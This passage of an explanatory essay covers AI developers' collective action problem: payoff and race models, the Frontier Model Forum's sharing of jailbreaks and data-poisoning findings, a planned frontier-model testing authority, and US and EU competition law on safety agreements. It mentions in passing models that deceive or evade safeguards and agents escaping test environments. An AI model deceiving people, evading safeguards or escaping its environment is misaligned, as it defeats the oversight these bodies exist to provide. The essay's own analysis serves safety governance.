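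The payoffs against a rushing rival (0 and 1) need to change only half as much as the payoffs against a careful rival (4 and 3) to have this effect. They count double because, at a threshold of one third, the rival is twice as likely to rush as to be careful. When companies distrust each other, compensating whoever is careful alone may therefore be more useful than advertising the benefits of everyone being careful.

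Real measures usually change several payoffs at once. For example, a fine of 1 for launching an untested model would lower the payoff of 3 to 2 and the payoff of 1 to 0. Being careful would then be the better choice whenever there was any chance that the rival would be careful too. Drug companies are in roughly this position.

Now suppose that rushing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, for example because the first company to launch would gain a lead in cyberattack and defence that others couldn't close for years. Rushing is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, and care is still worth 4*p*, so rushing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Trust no longer helps, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still prefers 5 to 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Auditors who only confirm that rivals are careful can't solve it, because solving it requires changing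 the payoffs.

Repetition can change the companies' incentives. Suppose they face the same choice with every new model, and each will rush forever once the other has rushed. A company that rushes today gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, instead of 4 every round. Being careful is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in four. Askell and colleagues therefore think that a one-off example makes cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid progress could make the choice close to one-off, if the winner of one round gets so far ahead that there is no next round.

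The threat of retaliation also works only if each company can see what the other did. This can be hard to judge, because care is a matter of degree, agreements can be vague, and a company may cut corners without realising it. If rivals treat every ambiguous case as cheating, they can lose trust in each other when neither meant to cheat, so some forgiveness is useful. Agreements should also name specific tests and dates, because two companies that have only promised to be "responsible" can each sincerely believe that the other broke the promise.

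### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which teams choose how careful to be, and not only whether to be careful. The teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
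- The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5, and loses to a team with a capability of 1 that takes none. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. These are the resulting chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

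| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a two-team race, halving the enmity between the teams nearly halves the risk of disaster. Going from two teams to five raises the risk sharply. Making every team's capability public also makes the race more dangerous, because the second team will cut its precautions if it has a chance of overtaking, so the leader has to cut its own first. With full enmity, the leader's safety level falls to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to cut precautions, because a small cut will probably not change who wins.

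There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues mostly recommend building trust, forming joint projects and merging teams. OpenAI made a pledge of this kind in 2018, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and so far it has kept competing with all of them.

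The race model seems to contradict Askell and colleagues, who want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other. The two can mostly be reconciled by separating information about what a company's model can do from information about what the company does to keep it safe. Evidence that a rival completed its safety tests raises trust and reveals little about who is ahead, while learning that the rival is only three weeks behind gives the leader a reason to skip a test.

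*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) questions this result. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, the new model adds a measure of how decisive a lead is. If leads hardly matter, no team gains by taking risks and the race is safe. As leads become more decisive, the race is at first most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, because teams may wrongly believe they are behind. Public knowledge of every team's capability becomes the most dangerous condition only when even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

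Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the losing team's carelessness can cause a disaster. Weaker teams become more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but every team is tempted to leave safety to the others. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on any one model, including theirs. Organisers can probably treat it as safe for companies to tell each other about their capabilities while the outcome of the race is still very uncertain, but it becomes less safe once a single breakthrough could decide the race.

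### Is the race real?

Both the payoff example and the race model assume that being first is worth a lot. But Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. AI development may also go on indefinitely, in which case a company that launches three months late loses only three months of sales.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the leading laboratories kept investing significantly in safety even while publishing results that showed how close they were to each other, which the original race model would not predict. This is good evidence against the extreme version of the model, in which close rivals drop nearly all precautions, but it doesn't show whether the laboratories spent enough.

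Another objection is that talk of a race can help cause one. Askell and colleagues warn that adversarial language about AI, and treating companies as if they cared only about profit, may become self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, a company that starts at *p* = 0.6 will be careful. If executives, investors and journalists then convince it that its rivals are ruthless, *p* might fall to 0.4, and the company will rush even though the payoffs haven't changed. Its rival sees this and rushes too, which seems to confirm the pessimistic view.

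Some AI company leaders say the race is real. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" that is outpacing scientists' understanding of AI. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Leaders who all want to go slower and haven't done so look very much like parties to a collective action problem. But it is easy to endorse a slowdown that everyone expects to fail, and a company can also use its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway. One way to test whether the companies would slow down together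 is to offer them a way to check on each other and see who accepts.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016. It soon admitted charities, universities and media organisations, so it comes closer to including all the stakeholders than any other body that AI companies have created. It mostly publishes voluntary guidance. Companies that endorsed its 2023 guidance on AI-generated media agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it, which lets outsiders compare their practices.

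The Partnership can't make its members do anything. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it saw no evidence that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved or consulted civil society. Baidu, the first Chinese member, left the same year. In terms of the payoff example, the Partnership helps companies learn what others regard as careful, but it doesn't change what they lose by being careful.

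Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum pays for some outside safety research through a fund that made its first grants in 2024. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data).

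According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and have used what they learned to write guidance on prompts that could help with either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. This is the Forum's own account, but it's easy to believe because the incentives favour sharing. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so everybody gains from a warning, and the company that gives it loses almost nothing even if the others share nothing in return.

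Delaying a release for six months has none of these advantages, so the Forum's success with jailbreaks is only weak evidence that its members could agree on something expensive. That success may still help them reach such an agreement. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies increase openness in small steps, because neither side gains much by cheating at any single step, and each success gives them a reason to risk a little more on the next.

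Sharing news of capability advances is harder to judge. A company that tells its rivals its new model can break into a well-defended network gives them a useful warning but also reveals how far ahead it is. To limit what it reveals, the company could give the details to the Forum's staff, who would pass on only what the others need to defend themselves.

Cooperation through the Forum also serves its members' commercial interests. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used it to share information about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs. Sharing this information is partly a safety measure, because distilled copies may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the three companies' prices, and customers who would like a cheaper model are not represented in the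 Forum.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, notes that Altman and Amodei published their own plans that month. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the government's role.

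Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would count as "frontier" if it reached set scores on regularly updated tests. Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards. The companies would help write the first tests, and the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, no frontier model could go on sale in the United States without passing. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

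A compulsory review would improve two of the payoffs. Every developer would lose the same 30 days, so a careful company would not fall behind (low exposure) and no company could gain by skipping the wait (low advantage). As long as the review is voluntary, only the companies that take part lose that time.

The White House considered a similar plan, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without it. They had been in discussions before Amodei's call in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes the plan as it stood at the end of that month. The three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively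 named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and were considering several well-known people for chief executive. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not set out how it would enforce the standards.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The planned Authority, late September 2026 |
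|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law, for most firms that deal with the public | Not at first, then yes for sale in the US | No law requires it |
| Who runs it | A board on which public members outnumber industry | A board with independent experts and open-source representatives | Chief executive not yet chosen |
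| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |

### Can it work without a government behind it?

The companies have modeled their planned Authority on FINRA but left out the features that give FINRA its power. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a brokerage firm that dislikes a decision can't resign and keep selling shares to the public. A member of the Authority could leave when a test result threatened an important launch, which is also when the other members would most need it to stay.

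Two American attempts at industry self-regulation suggest that supervision matters a great deal. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Chemical companies ran a programme called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside inspectors. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were improving their environmental record more slowly than companies that had not joined. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear institute has the better reputation, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its work and punish offenders.

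This comparison covers only two bodies, and they differ in other ways. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so operators have an unusually strong reason to watch each other. AI developers may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for everyone. That makes the outcome worse for developers if they all rush, which helps cooperation. But the chemical industry also had a disaster to worry about, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and its programme still did badly.

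Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. Political control is a reasonable concern, because such a regulator could favour friendly companies or ignore risks the president thinks are imaginary. But an agency whose leaders the president can't easily dismiss would avoid much of the problem.

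A voluntary body could also delay the law that would make it effective. Askell and colleagues point out that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation. But someone has to work out how to test these models before a law can require testing, and most of the people who know how work for the companies. If the Authority's rules included a date on which it would ask Congress to make its tests compulsory, outsiders could tell whether the companies saw the Authority as a first step toward regulation or a substitute for it.

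The Authority's funding will matter too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written before the companies dropped federal oversight, compares industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies' money not pay for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested", though it could pay for shared testing equipment. It also recommends that the body have guaranteed access to models. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need much better security than an ordinary trade association.

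Even without a government, members could bind themselves by contract. Each could leave a large deposit with an independent trustee and would lose it if it launched a model without the agreed tests. In the payoff example, a deposit worth 1 would have the same effect as the fine. Even in the harsher version, where rushing against a careful rival is worth 5, any deposit worth more than 1 would make being careful the better choice. Insurers and large customers could add to the pressure by asking for the Authority's certificate. Competition law would limit what members could agree to, particularly whether they could slow down together.

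### Who is missing from the Authority

A deposit does not restrain companies that never sign the agreement. Suppose a careful developer has three rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, and a single rival that rushes would leave it with nothing. The chance that all three are careful is 51%, just above the 50% threshold for staying careful. With a fourth rival, the chance falls to 41%, so the developer should rush. Leaving out one serious competitor can therefore undo an agreement among all the others.

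Meta is an obvious candidate for that fourth rival. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but is not one of the three companies behind the Authority. Those three may have found it easier to start small, which is often sensible, but a company that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to accept them later.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have more to fear from the rules themselves. Suppose the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. This is a reasonable requirement, but published weights can't be recalled, so it would effectively ban open frontier models. Such a ban might be justified, but it would also remove competitors of the companies that wrote it. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under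 the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the companies could easily answer his complaint by adopting Hassabis's suggestion of seats for open-source representatives and publishing the reasons for any rule that open models can't meet.

Chinese laboratories are harder to bring in. Hassabis wanted the tests to apply to frontier models from any country, but only a law could keep an untested foreign model out of the American market. Rivalry between the American and Chinese governments also makes it harder for companies to trust each other. The Authority could at least publish its methods and offer to test any developer's model on equal terms. A Chinese company that wanted to sell to cautious customers abroad might accept.

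The public has the least say. The Council on Foreign Relations expects people to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines the effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. It also expects governments in Europe and Asia to hesitate before accepting standards from a body that American companies pay for. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The three companies could adopt the same rule without anyone's permission, but they would need to let outside groups choose the public members.

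## When competition law limits safety agreements

Suppose the leading AI developers promise each other not to release a new model without six months of testing. No company would then fall behind the others by waiting, so the promise would solve their collective action problem. But it would also be an agreement among the largest sellers in a market to hold back their products, which is the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent. Their customers, who are also stakeholders, could sue.

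### How US law sorts agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints, mostly using two tests to identify them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, works out how both tests would apply to AI companies.

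Some agreements harm customers so reliably that courts treat them as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Rivals who fix prices, divide up customers or jointly restrict output usually break the law even if their motives are good. If two developers agreed to fund safety research by setting a minimum price for their safest models, a court would probably refuse to consider the research.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They look at an agreement's purpose and effects, and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A court would normally apply this rule to two developers that share computers to test whether their models could help someone make a bioweapon. The developers would probably win, though such a case can take years and require a lot of expensive economic evidence.

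Both tests apply only if there is an agreement. A company can slow down on its own, and two companies that happen to slow down at the same time have not broken the law by doing so. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what rivals said to each other.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and anyone who lost money can all bring cases, so a company can't protect itself just by staying on good terms with the administration. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. For example, if ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value for six months because companies had agreed to delay better models, the losses would be $120 million and the damages $360 million.

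### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to prevent its members from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work and endanger the public. AI companies make much the same argument when they warn that a race leads to corner-cutting on safety.

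In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence without deciding whether low bids made bridges less safe. Congress had already decided, when it passed the Sherman Act, that competition is good for quality as well as price. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Anyone who believes competition is harmful has to persuade Congress to change the law.

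Some safety arguments can still succeed in court. In 1999 the Supreme Court considered a California dental association's limits on advertising and found that they might plausibly help competition, because patients can't easily judge dentists' claims. It sent the case back for a fuller analysis. A shared safety test for AI could get similar treatment because, unlike an agreement to slow development, it gives buyers information about safety. If every developer publishes results from the same test, a hospital can choose the safer diagnostic model, and developers have to compete on safety.

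The 1978 decision also affects whose interests a court considers. If companies agree to a delay that makes a cyberattack on a power grid less likely, most of the people it protects are not their customers. A judge who weighs only effects on competition has no obvious way to count that benefit, so the court gives the least weight to the non-users who most need the agreement. A legislature can weigh their safety against customers' losses, which is a strong reason to leave the most restrictive decisions to legislatures.

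The engineers' case was about price, and a court might hesitate to apply it where thousands of people could die. But no one has yet won that argument, so a company that relied on it would be taking a risk.

### Five kinds of cooperation, from low to high risk

The ratings in this table are judgments based on Felstead's analysis and on older cases from other industries.

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would raise the risk |
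|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | A warning about a fault does not limit what anyone sells | Adding launch dates, prices or customers' names |
| Joint safety research | Low | A federal law requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason | Agreeing when to use the results |
| Common test standards | Low to medium | Buyers can compare products, and each company still decides what to sell | Shutting rivals out, or writing a test that only they will fail |
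| Agreed release conditions | Medium to high | Each company gives up part of its own decision to release | Penalties, long delays, or conditions unrelated to a specific danger |
| An agreed slowdown | High | A court could treat it as a plain restriction on output | No specific danger, no end date and no outside review |

Incident reports carry the least antitrust risk, because a developer can tell its rivals how its agents escaped from a test environment without revealing anything about its prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies in a statement about sharing cybersecurity information, and the following year Congress passed an antitrust exemption for exchanging information on cyber threats. Congress originally set that exemption to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force. Officials do watch what else companies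 exchange. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that the division discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day".

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, including experimental testing of models. If the partners notify the government, a plaintiff who sues them can recover only actual losses, not three times that amount. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead thinks deeper collaboration that included unreleased models would catch more problems, but access to those models could also let a competitor infer commercial plans.

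The Act does not cover restrictions on selling or distributing products. In the 1950s and 1960s, American carmakers ran a joint research programme on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay those controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise begin with honest joint research and end up agreeing that none of them will adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

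Test standards are riskier because they can keep a competitor out of the market. In 1980, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join an American fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1988. AI companies could do something similar by writing a test that no open model can pass.

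US law gives standards bodies a reason to include other stakeholders. The research Act also protects these bodies, but only if their procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify, because three companies would run it at first. Even if it did, the Act would protect only the body, not the companies taking part.

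Whether a company can still refuse a release condition matters a great deal. If an independent tester certifies models but developers may sell uncertified ones, customers can decide how much the certificate is worth. Developers who promise each other not to sell uncertified models, however, have restricted output. A deposit that a company would lose by launching early would make such a promise credible, but it would also be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. Cloud companies would take a similar risk if they jointly refused to run uncertified models. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue over utilities' refusal to supply gas to burners without an industry association's seal.

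### Four ways to arrange a pause

Some ways for companies to slow down together are much safer under competition law than others. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
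- If developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable. They have agreed to limit research and supply, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing the benefits.
- If each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause, one company's failed test still stops another company's work. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason, but not a safe one.
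- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate competition law.

In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to help it on terms to be settled case by case. OpenAI could stop competing without any agreement, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help. Felstead warns that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

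### What happened in autumn 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12, 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Amodei already knew that competition law might be an obstacle. In the essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least enable them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

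President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. The closest he came to a threat was the warning *'Traitors beware'*, which Raw Story (2026) used as a headline. The warning had no legal force of its own, but the president chooses the people who run the Justice Department.

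Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but the companies were still asking for an exemption in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

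On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mostly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers will get less for their money. As evidence that the alleged coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

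The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement between the companies. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a safety measure, arguing that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through self-serving deals.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives who support the same idea in public may each be giving their own opinion, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint needs facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar conduct. But saying yes to a rival's proposal is more than similar conduct, and doing it in public is no defence. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which will be difficult if no company slowed down.

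The FTC could act on less evidence, because its own statute lets it challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had offered a rival a truce during a conference call with investors. An executive should get legal advice before publishing an essay that invites competitors to slow down, however good the reasons are.

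Officials criticised the companies' request for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is far more than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay and would move the request from the bottom of the risk scale to the top. A company that wants only to share findings on dangerous behaviour should ask for that separately.

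*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI but praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" as they signed a voluntary accord on reviewing the technology. Even if officials approve the companies' meetings under that accord, their approval may not protect agreements made there from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies did not gain antitrust immunity because federal officials knew about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices.

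There appears to have been no ruling in the subscribers' suit by early December.

### Should the law change?

Some lawyers think competition law needs no change. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. This seems right for incident reports, research and open test standards. But companies may avoid lawful cooperation because they fear an investigation or a lawsuit, and Anthropic was already asking for clearer guidance in 2024. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with even less guidance.

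New guidance would be the quickest remedy, since the agencies could issue it without Congress. A group of companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its plan. The department can answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable answer states only the department's present intention, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Felstead suspects that AI companies have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. Officials can speed up the process. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised answers within a week for some health projects, and it cleared a plan by several drug companies to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments.

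A statutory exemption would protect companies from private suits as well. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one, modelled on the cybersecurity exemption, that would cover exchanging information or assistance to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports this draft and suggests amending the research Act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence when they carry out voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, but the current president is unlikely to approve a slowdown.

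The case against an exemption is that it would let a few companies set the pace of a whole industry without anyone else having a say. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The companies may be sincere, but even a sincere agreement can keep out a new competitor, and an exemption would still protect it.

Public regulation avoids most competition-law problems, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make agreements with each other. Legislators can hear from smaller developers, customers and affected non-users before they decide, and companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law. A US state can also authorise companies to restrict competition if it states the policy clearly and supervises them closely. In 2015 the US Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board,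 because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise them. An industry body for AI would face the same objection.

Guidance is probably best for the three least risky kinds of cooperation, and legislation is probably best for release conditions and slowdowns. But if a sudden danger appeared before Congress had acted, each company would have to decide alone, publish its reasons and hope that the others did the same.

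### The Chamber of Commerce survey

On November 17, 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a survey of its own panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, such as prompt business review letters.

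The quoted answers vary widely. One expert preferred regulation in advance because developers had "already proven" that their incentives do not keep people safe. Another warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies have the authority or expertise to trade competition for safety. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

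The survey is useful for these arguments but weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The Chamber chose the panel, wrote the question and summarised the answers, and it did not publish how many people replied or how many held each view. One of the question's two options combined "an exemption or guidance", although these are very different remedies.

### How EU law compares

European Union law also separates agreements that are harmful by nature from those a regulator has to assess by their effects, but it gives companies a more explicit defence. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs and leaves real competition in the market. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this defence to approve an agreement between manufacturers to stop making the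 least energy-efficient washing machines. The Commission counted the environmental benefit as well as the savings on electricity bills.

That decision makes an agreement to withhold dangerous models more likely to be lawful in Europe than in the United States, though companies would still have to prove that each restriction was necessary. Rivals get automatic protection for joint research only if their combined market share is at most 25%, which the leading developers might well exceed. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could break the same rule by agreeing to do no more safety testing than the legal minimum.

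### Precautions that lower the risk

A company that wants to work with its rivals can reduce the legal risk considerably, though not to zero, by designing the cooperation carefully.

- Keep the scope narrow. Write down the specific danger, such as agents escaping from test environments, and set an end date. If the project is joint research, notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing the agreement so that the limit on damages applies.
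- Open the membership to any developer that meets published technical criteria, including small companies, foreign ones and makers of open models. Give anyone who is refused a written reason and an appeal.
- Exchange no commercial data. Prices, customers, costs, launch dates and the size of planned models stay out of the room. If a company can't explain a safety problem without them, it should give the details only to an independent tester.
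- Leave each company free to make its own release decisions. Members can discuss what a test result means, but should not tell each other whether or when they will launch.
- Invite outside observers, such as a competition lawyer, an independent safety researcher and someone from a consumer group. They should be able to see the agenda beforehand, stop a discussion that strays into prices or launch dates, and publish minutes with dangerous technical details removed.

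## Involving outside parties in government rules for AI

Government rules spare rival developers the legal risk of making agreements with each other, but other parties still need a way to influence what the rules require. Their influence depends on which consultation methods officials use, how early officials use them, and which parties have the resources to respond.

### What each tool is good for

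| Tool | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Finding faults in a draft, since anyone can respond | Officials can ignore it, and paid professionals write most of the detailed answers |
| Advisory body | Expert advice that continues for years | Whoever appoints the members largely determines the advice |
| Working group | Drafting technical rules | It takes months of work, which large companies can spare more easily than charities |
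| Public hearing | Questioning powerful people on the record | Few witnesses and little time |
| Citizens' assembly | Weighing values against each other | It is slow, and politicians can shelve the result |
| Duty on companies to consult | Decisions about single products that no ministry would ever examine | A vague duty is easy to satisfy |

Written comments can change a government's plans when the opposition is strong enough. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, which it called its preferred option. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case and 3% backed the government's preferred option. Ministers later dropped that preference. The respondents chose to take part, and many earned their living from creative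 work, so the 88% is poor evidence of national opinion, though it strongly suggests that a group with a high stake would not accept the plan.

The advice an advisory body gives depends heavily on who its members are. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to advise it on AI ethics. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that only four were ethicists. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, industry members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. The EU's AI Act gives more power to a panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert regulators to a dangerous general-purpose model. The regulators can then investigate it.

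Hearings create a public record of witnesses' positions, though they rarely produce new information about technology. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate panel that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and because both statements are on the record, anyone can ask him to explain the change.

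### Two experiments with randomly chosen citizens

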